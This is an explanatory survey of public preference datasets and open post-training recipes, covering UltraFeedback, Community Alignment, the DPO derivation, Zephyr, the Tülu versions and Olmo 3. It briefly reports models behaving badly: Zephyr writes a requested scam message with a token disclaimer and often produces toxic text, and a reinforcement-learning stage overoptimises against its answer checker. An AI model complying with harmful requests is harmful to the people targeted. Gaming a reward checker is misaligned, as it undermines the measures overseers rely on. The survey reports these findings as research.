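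Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt.

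### The answers that raters never saw

Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to address a flaw in how earlier datasets obtained their candidate answers, which could be too similar to reveal differences in people's preferences. For example, when a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both answers are secular, people's choices can't show this difference.

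To find out how often this happens, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, separately from the annotators. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. The team chose three of the answers to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team also had 21 leading models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. This range covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

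Sampling more answers from the same model did not help much. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included at least one answer with traditional values. When the team instead asked a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", that share rose to 60%.

The team used PRISM's prompts to test the effect on training. GPT-4o chose whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and the team trained Llama models on these choices. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, beat the versions they had started from little more often than chance. Those trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show how well models would learn real people's values. It does show that models learn little from even perfectly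 consistent labels if the answers barely differ in the relevant respect.

### UltraFeedback

Because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, many open models have used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by gathering 63,967 instructions and having four language models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. They gave GPT-4 the four answers together, and it scored each for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness and wrote a critique of it.

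A researcher can turn the scores into preference pairs by averaging each answer's four scores and pairing a higher average with a lower one. If the averages are 4.5, 4, 4 and 2.5, the instruction yields five pairs, because the two middle answers tie. Without ties, four answers give six pairs, or about 384,000 over the whole dataset. Cui's team counted 340,025, so GPT-4 presumably scored both answers equally in about one pair in nine. Many training recipes use only one pair per instruction. Zephyr's developers, for example, paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, chosen at random.

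Scoring the four answers together was meant to make the scores more consistent, and splitting quality into four aspects to make them less ambiguous. Neither step removes GPT-4's systematic biases, such as its bias toward long answers.

UltraFeedback also had errors in its overall scores, which GPT-4 had given separately from the four aspect scores. In late 2023, the data-labelling company Argilla sorted the answers by overall score and found that some rated 10 out of 10 had extremely negative critiques. Anyone who had built pairs from the overall score had therefore trained models to prefer some very bad answers. Argilla avoided the problem by averaging the aspect scores instead, and Cui's team later corrected the data.

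UltraFeedback's instructions also included questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A high TruthfulQA score is therefore not good evidence that a model trained on this data is truthful. Later versions of the dataset leave these questions out.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | Anthropic's models | 115 crowdworkers | MIT |
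| OpenAssistant | 69,614 assistant messages | Mostly volunteers | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | About 40,000 pairs | Various models | Paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 21 models | 1,500 participants | CC BY 4.0 for people's text, non-commercial for models' answers |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | A Llama model | 3,603 paid annotators | Open source |
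| UltraFeedback | 340,025 pairs | 17 models | GPT-4 | MIT |

### What do raters reward?

Reading a few hundred pairs gives only a rough idea of what a dataset teaches, and most audits have tested features that the researchers already suspected, such as length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds features automatically. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents the difference with 32 features, only about four of which apply to any one pair. GPT-5 reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

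The features seem to capture much of what mattered to raters. Their improvement over chance in predicting choices was about two-thirds that of a trained reward model. When annotators in Community Alignment explained a choice, their explanation matched at least one feature that applied to the pair of responses 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that did not apply.

The method revealed large differences between four of the datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The figures are changes in win rate, in percentage points:

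| Dataset | Raised an answer's win rate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14); asserting a definite opinion (−8) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of abstract advice (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
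| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |

Reddit users, whose upvotes form a fifth dataset, favored slang and personal anecdotes. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that combining datasets, as many training recipes do, may train a model on contradictory preferences.

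Movva's team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so these results don't show how well raters recognise a correct solution. The results are also only correlations, which can mislead. For example, annotators in Community Alignment seemed to dislike sustainability, but three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva's team read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The request for diverse values had probably led the model to bring it up. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant.

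On Chatbot Arena, the dislike of refusals was partly a preference for harmful content. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly chose the other, which had often complied. A reward model that Movva's team trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After the team reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the benchmark's other subjects.

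This repair is effective and takes little work, but the 1,000 labels were not clerical errors like the ones in UltraFeedback. The users had presumably chosen the answers they wanted, and the researchers overruled them. Overruling users is easy to defend for toxic requests, but it would be harder if the feature were a political opinion or a tone of voice.

### When raters disagree for good reasons

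The earlier calculation, in which 63% agreement implied that a quarter of the labels were wrong, assumed that every pair has a better answer. For many prompts this is false. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, list several reasons why people choose differently, including their backgrounds, beliefs and expertise, and the ambiguity of language. One rater may care most about accuracy and another about politeness or clarity. The paper represents this with a separate set of weights for each person:

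r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of answer y to prompt x, such as how detailed or polite it is. The features are the same for everyone, but the weights θ differ from person to person, so two people can agree on the features of every answer and still prefer different answers.

A standard reward model uses one set of weights for all annotators. Movva's team estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, though most preferred lists. To simplify, suppose that 18% of people always choose paragraphs and the other 82% always choose lists. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices by scoring lists 1.5 points higher, since sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. It would give the same gap if every person chose lists 82% of the time. An assistant trained to maximise this score will tend to write lists for everybody, including the 18% who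 always choose paragraphs.

If ten people judged the same pair, their choices would reveal the split but not its cause. To tell a stable difference in taste from indecision, researchers need many choices by the same person, linked by an annotator ID. PRISM and Community Alignment provide this, while HH-RLHF does not identify its raters. Movva and colleagues used the IDs in Community Alignment to adjust the weight a model gives to paragraphs and lists for each annotator. With 16 conversations per annotator, this improved the model's predictions of their later choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure. The gain is small because the team adjusted only one of many features. They deliberately left political features alone to avoid giving people only answers that confirm their views.

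A label also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgments are treated as "human preferences" in general, although a project manager or client often decides which values they should apply. OpenAssistant told its volunteers to rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers no such detailed rule, and the choices in HH-RLHF count against uncertainty. These two datasets may therefore teach a model different things about honesty even if their raters had similar views. The instructions for both datasets are public, but Chalkidis found that the companies behind the large commercial models disclose little about how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

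Publishing more about raters also puts their privacy at risk, since prompts and choices can reveal a person's health, identity or beliefs. Gao and Yang propose releasing artificial preference data instead. Their method groups similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group, adding enough random noise that no single record has much influence on the result. A language model then generates new answers to public prompts, and the reward models score them to identify the best and worst.

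Gao and Yang used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on artificial data derived from HH-RLHF. It achieved a win rate of 56%, compared with 37% for the same model trained on the real data. The artificial data contained new answers as well as new labels, so the improvement may have come from training on better-written text than Anthropic's models produced in 2022, rather than from more accurate labels.

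## How did Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo turn public data into full training recipes?

Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo combined public instruction data and preference pairs into recipes for turning a base model into an assistant. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built Zephyr in 2023 with two training stages. The Allen Institute for AI developed Tülu over three versions and applied the lessons to Olmo, its own fully open models. From Zephyr onwards, all these recipes used direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduced the compute needed to learn from preference pairs to a level a small group could manage.

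### From RLHF to the DPO loss

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF is often unstable, and it is slow because the assistant has to keep writing new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to skip this step and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs.

Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective. Training maximises the average reward of the answers that the assistant π writes, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref (usually the SFT model):

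r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ]

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best assistant, π*, multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. We can check this solution by rewriting the quantity being maximised as β · log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the quantity.

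Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the starting model writes each equally often. With β = 1, the better answer's probability rises to e / (e + 1), or 73%. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker, and the probability rises to 88%.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

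r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. The remaining terms are probabilities that the two models assign to two known answers, which are easy to compute. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

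loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

In an example pair with β at 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer, so the assistant is now about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The log-ratio for the rejected answer is −1, so the assistant is about 0.37 times as likely to write it. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is sigmoid(0.3), or about 57%, and the loss is the negative log of that probability, about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

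Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong ranking, here about 43%, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. Rafailov's team found that a simpler version of the method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one would give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though the assistant would then be less likely than before to write either answer. DPO therefore learns from how the two answers differ, whether or not the chosen answer is good.

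Rafailov and colleagues prefer that the starting model write both answers in each pair, but public datasets usually contain other models' answers. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers so that the starting model resembles it.

### Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) applied DPO to Mistral 7B, then the strongest base model of its size. For SFT, they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their first model often got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

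Zephyr used UltraFeedback for its DPO stage, with β set to 0.1. It drew the rejected answers at random, instead of always taking the worst, to keep the pairs varied and harder to tell apart. No human labelled any data for the project. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips, or 32 to 64 chip-hours, compared with 24 chip-hours for Alpaca.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above Llama 2 Chat 70B (6.86), which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, and below GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.94). On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, while Llama 2 Chat 70B won 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

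To find out which stages mattered, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over the data at each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model never learned the format of a conversation. When asked what position you are in after overtaking the second person in a race, it correctly answered second place, but then repeatedly printed the markers that separate speakers' turns instead of ending its response.

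Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both benchmarks, but after one pass over the preference data the gain on AlpacaEval was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score. The evidence is better for the final model, which made three passes. By then it ranked nearly every training pair correctly, usually a sign of memorisation, yet its benchmark scores had kept rising. The models in the last two rows trained on the same high-scoring answers, but only the one that also trained on the rejected answers improved.

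GPT-4 scored Zephyr's training data and also judged both benchmarks. Tunstall's team warned that GPT-4 favours long answers that may be wrong, as well as models trained on its own judgements. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,721 characters, two and a half times the length of GPT-4's.

The Zephyr team trained only for helpfulness and left safety for later work. When asked to write a scam text message, the DPO model wrote one and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts meant to elicit hateful text about particular groups. Zephyr produced toxic output 64% of the time, while Llama 2 Chat 7B practically never did. A model can therefore score well with judges despite having almost no safety training. This makes Zephyr a useful starting point for testing safety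 methods but a poor example of an aligned assistant.

### Twelve instruction datasets on one base model

Four months before Zephyr, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had published the first Tülu, whose name refers to a hybrid camel. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, wanted to know which public instruction datasets were worth using. Other developers had tested their models on different bases with different benchmarks, so no one could separate the effect of the data from the rest. Wang's team fine-tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on each of twelve datasets and on two mixtures. Some of the results were:

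| Training data | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) | AlpacaEval win rate | Toxic output (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 28.6 | 43.2 | – | 82.6% |
| Worked reasoning (CoT) | 40.0 | 23.7 | 47.8 | 6.0% | 43.9% |
| Alpaca | 9.5 | 29.9 | 31.1 | 21.9% | 58.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 15.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 58.1% | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 70.5% | 2.5% |
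| Mixture of human-written data | 38.5 | 25.0 | 47.0 | 35.0% | 76.9% |
| The same plus GPT-written data (Tülu) | 40.5 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 56.5% | 0.1% |

No dataset was best at everything, but the broadest mixture had the best average score. The worked-reasoning set nearly tripled the mathematics score, partly because it includes GSM8K's own training questions, but GPT-4 almost never rated the resulting model's answers as better. Most datasets lowered the model's score on TyDiQA or GSM8K, probably because they contain little text in languages other than English and few worked solutions.

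Across these models, AlpacaEval win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter Tülu to a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data, although 18 expert annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the choice of data. Trained on the same mixture, a 7-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 22.2 on the six tests, a Pythia model 26.2, LLaMA 38.3 and Llama 2 45.7. Wang and colleagues agreed with Gudibande's team that imitation models had not matched ChatGPT. But because the datasets differed so much in their effects, Wang's team expected imitation data that covered a wide range of skills to bring significant gains.

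### DPO at 70 billion parameters

Tülu 2, released in November 2023, switched to Llama 2 and a smaller, better instruction mixture of 326,154 examples. The new mixture improved the average score by 13% at 7 billion parameters but by only 1% at 70 billion, so larger models seem to depend less on the quality of instruction data.

Ivison and colleagues then used UltraFeedback and Zephyr's unchanged DPO settings to train all three sizes of the model. Tunstall's team had not known whether the method would work at a much larger scale, but it did. The largest run took about a week on 512 cores of Google's AI chips.

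| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 50.4 | 34.0 | 46.4 | 73.9% | 6.30 | 1,248 |
| 7B, SFT and DPO | 50.7 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 85.1% | 6.27 | 1,437 |
| 70B, SFT | 67.3 | 73.0 | 53.6 | 86.6% | 7.49 | 1,011 |
| 70B, SFT and DPO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 35.8 | 95.1% | 7.89 | 1,414 |

After DPO, GPT-4 chose the model's answers more often, but performance on knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. At 7 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11 points while the MT-Bench score stayed flat, so whether a method appears to work can depend on the test, even when the judge is the same. DPO also made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers 40% longer.

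The drop in TyDiQA performance is the most serious side effect, and the chat benchmarks did not show it. Ivison's team attributed the drop to preference data that was almost entirely in English.

Ivison and colleagues also tested QLoRA, a popular way to save memory by compressing the base model and training only a small set of added parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model won 56.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with QLoRA and 73.9% without it, though the gap was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model. Academic groups often use such methods because they lack hardware, so they may underestimate how much a dataset can improve a model.

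### The stages of Tülu 3

Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well in chat but lagged behind company models in mathematics and in following precise instructions. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. They chose the skills to improve, collected prompts for each, and trained the models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

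The prompts came from public datasets and from GPT-4o. To keep the GPT-4o prompts varied, the team asked the model to write problems from the point of view of some 250,000 invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher. The team left out ShareGPT, which the first two Tülu versions had used, because the people who shared their conversations had never agreed to have them used for training.

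To keep test questions out of the training data, the team searched for sequences of eight tokens shared by a training prompt and a test question. It flagged a test question if such sequences covered more than half of it. This method also catches mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers, but it can miss a full paraphrase. A dataset counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any benchmark. The team then dropped the whole dataset or, if that would have hurt performance too much, only the matching prompts. It removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a widely used mathematics dataset. Scores fell slightly after these removals. Leaked questions may have been inflating them, but the smaller training mixture could also explain the drop.

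Lambert's team used 939,344 prompts for the SFT stage, then retrained the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Removing the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the persona data lowered the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", from 72.8 to 53.6. Removing the safety data lowered the average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7 but left most other scores about the same. The team concluded that safety training is largely independent of the other skills.

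Training the same model several times with different random seeds gave average scores between 59.8 and 60.1 at 8 billion parameters, but between 70.0 and 72.6 at 70 billion. A two-point difference between two large models may therefore be due to chance, and most research groups can afford only one training run at that size.

### Tülu 3's preference pairs

Lambert and colleagues made new preference pairs with UltraFeedback's method, but used newer models to write the answers and GPT-4o to rate them. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the Tülu SFT model. Including this on-policy data made DPO work better on average than using only other models' answers. A plausible reason is that training on the model's own answers corrects things it actually does, while many differences between two other models' answers are unrelated to its behavior. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model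 had 271,409 pairs, of which the team lists 19,444 as on-policy.

Lambert's team ran many smaller experiments on the preference data:

- More prompts helped, but more pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without adding prompts left the average unchanged.
- The choice of judge hardly mattered. Models trained on labels from five different judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore use a judge that no company can withdraw.
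- Extra pairs for mathematics and coding did not improve those skills. Extra pairs for precise instructions did. To make them, GPT-4o loosened one requirement in a prompt and answered the looser version, and this answer became the rejected one for the original prompt.

The team also switched to a length-normalised DPO loss, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Ordinary DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so long answers can produce large log-ratios simply because they have more tokens. In the earlier example, if the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the margin with β = 5 is 5 × (2/200 + 1/100) = 0.1, which implies a 52.5% preference for the chosen answer.

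The settings mattered more than length normalisation. Starting from a model with an average score of 55.7, length-normalised DPO on the same data produced averages from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes. Ordinary DPO, tried with only one combination of settings, averaged 55.2. A researcher who tries each method with only one combination could easily rank them wrongly.

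### Rewards from checkable answers

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program. The model receives 10 points for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, minus the usual penalty for drift. About half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems with known solutions, and the rest contained instructions that a program could verify, such as a required number of words. A model cannot earn this reward by writing at length or sounding confident, but it can still learn to satisfy the checker at the expense of other abilities. Lambert's team saw this overoptimisation when they weakened the drift penalty, and average scores across all the tests usually fell.

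The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows after each stage:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Overall average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Most of the improvement came from DPO, which had barely changed mathematics scores in Tülu 2. The gains from RLVR are smaller and appear mainly on the three tests it targeted. They may be slightly overstated, because the team picked the final checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval. The safety average fell after both DPO and RLVR, by almost eight points in total, but stayed well above the 75.2 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

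At 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 and Meta's assistant 62.9. Since both started from the same base model, the difference must come from post-training. Lambert's team also claims that Tülu 3 beats all open-weight models of similar size, but Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 66.5 in the team's own results. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu outscored the comparable Qwen model by 76.2 to 72.8, partly because Qwen lost points for not following the expected answer format.

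The final training runs for the 8-billion-parameter model took about 860 chip-hours, or roughly $1,700 at $2 an hour. This includes training a reward model that helped to start the last stage. GPT-4o's ratings of the preference data cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The labels cost far more than the final training, though neither figure includes the many experiments that led to the recipe.

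### Learning from two weak answers

Geng's team, from the same two institutions, asked whether preference data must come from strong models. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected when a model imitates weaker ones. DPO on pairs with the same chosen answers raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

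Geng and colleagues call their explanation the delta learning hypothesis. If the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some useful respect, the model can learn from the difference and surpass the chosen answer in that respect. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers.

In a simple test of the idea, the team treated the number of bold section headings as if it were quality. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on answers with two or three headings, fewer than it normally wrote:

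| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, the model turned almost every word into a heading. This confirms the hypothesis, but it is also a danger because the model learned to use more headings rather than to use three. It would presumably exaggerate any other difference between chosen and rejected answers, including unintended ones.

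In a more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The chosen answers could be no better than what it already produced, yet its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the score to 63.2, and plain fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels shows that not just any DPO training would have produced it.

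Geng's team then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without strong models. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version write every rejected one. They used no judge, assuming that the larger model would usually write the better answer. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of eleven benchmarks.

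In a similar experiment, training on pairs of answers from two small Llama models improved the Tülu SFT model's accuracy on GSM8K, although both small models were worse at these problems than the student. Fine-tuning on the weak answers reduced its accuracy. Lambert's team had found that its new pairs beat UltraFeedback by more at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and had suggested that this was because UltraFeedback's answers came mostly from models weaker than the larger student. The experiment complicates that explanation, because weak answers can still be useful in pairs. Geng and colleagues also found that the chosen answers must not be much worse than the student's own. Above that threshold, the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters most.

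*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much smaller benefits. It trained Qwen2 1.5B Instruct on answers from five pairs of models, always preferring the larger model's answers, and compared the results with training on the preference mix for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. The single pairs improved the average over seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, while the OLMo mix improved it by 3.18. A wider gap in size did not reliably help. Preferring a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one added 0.17 points, about the same as when the larger model had 4 billion parameters.

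The OLMo mix might simply have suited its own model family, but the single pairs also did worse when the student was the OLMo 2 model the mix was designed for. All these students were much smaller than Geng's 8-billion-parameter model, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that whether delta learning matches Tülu 3 depends on the student or the choice of models, and that researchers should test a new pair before relying on it.

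### Olmo 3 and Dolci

Tülu 3 applied an open recipe to a base model whose training data was secret. The Allen Institute removed this limitation by applying the recipe to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did this first and came with the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with three main versions. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO so that researchers can study reinforcement learning on the base model alone.

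Dolci contains the post-training data for all three, with separate sets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues based its preference pairs on delta learning. For Think, they report that these pairs improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared the model for reinforcement learning, and that scores rose at every stage. For Instruct, they added multi-turn conversations. They also adjusted the lengths of the answers in the pairs to encourage short replies, because DPO had made answers longer in Tülu 2. The later reinforcement learning kept the answers brief.

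The team also extended RLVR from mathematics and precise instructions to code and general chat, and made it four times faster. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model for longer to produce Olmo 3.1, which solves 80.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. The open-weight Qwen 3 32B solves 80.8%, and the OLMo 2 assistant of the same size, which does not reason at length, solves 4.6%. Olmo 3.1 is further behind Qwen 3 on GPQA, which tests science knowledge (57.5% against 67.3%), perhaps because Qwen's developers trained on about six times as many tokens.

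### Changing one stage at a time

Because Lambert's team had published the SFT checkpoint and the prompts, Geng's team could replace only the preference pairs and attribute the result to the new pairs. With Zephyr's or Tülu's published data, a researcher can also keep the post-training fixed and change the base model. When Lambert's team did this with the Tülu 3 SFT data, the MATH score was 31.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, 49.4 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 56.4 on a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. The same data can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on the base model's pretraining.

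An outsider can also start the last stage, RLVR, from different checkpoints. Lambert's team ran it from an SFT model and from a DPO model. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the one that started from the DPO model usually did better on the test. Someone who compared only the training rewards might have concluded that the DPO stage was unnecessary.

Olmo 3 also lets researchers change how the base model is trained. Ettinger's team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in a late phase of 100 billion tokens, so the base model has been trained on them before post-training begins. A researcher who suspects that a behaviour comes from this text can take the checkpoint from before that phase, change the text and continue training. The team also released samples of 10 billion tokens for this phase and 150 billion for the main one, so that groups with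 little computing power can run smaller versions of the experiment.

The stages partly depend on each other, however. If a researcher changes the SFT data, the on-policy answers in the published preference pairs no longer come from the model being trained. Reusing those pairs keeps the preference data constant but suits the new model less well, while generating new pairs changes two stages at once. The best β and learning rate may also change. In Tülu 3's tests, poor settings lowered scores by up to ten points, which is more than most of the differences researchers try to measure in such experiments.

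## What alignment experiments have open models made possible?

Researchers have used open models to compare training methods under the same conditions and to repeat experiments that companies first ran on private models. They have also trained known faults into open models to test methods for finding such faults.

### Simulated raters in AlpacaFarm

Researchers who compare ways of learning from human preferences normally need people to label the training pairs and judge the finished models. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues used language models, mainly from OpenAI, for both tasks. Labelling 1,000 pairs cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers.

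The team built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts. These agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, while another person agreed with it 66% of the time. For the training labels, the team also reversed 25% of the choices at random, because people are inconsistent. If the simulated raters prefer an answer with probability p, the probability that the final label favours it is

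0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

This is above 50% whenever p is. A preference of 80% becomes 65%, so the noise makes each label less informative but doesn't change which answer gets more labels on average.

Dubois's team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and trained it further by several methods, once with simulated labels and once with human ones. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, with simulated raters judging the first set of models and people judging the second:

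| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

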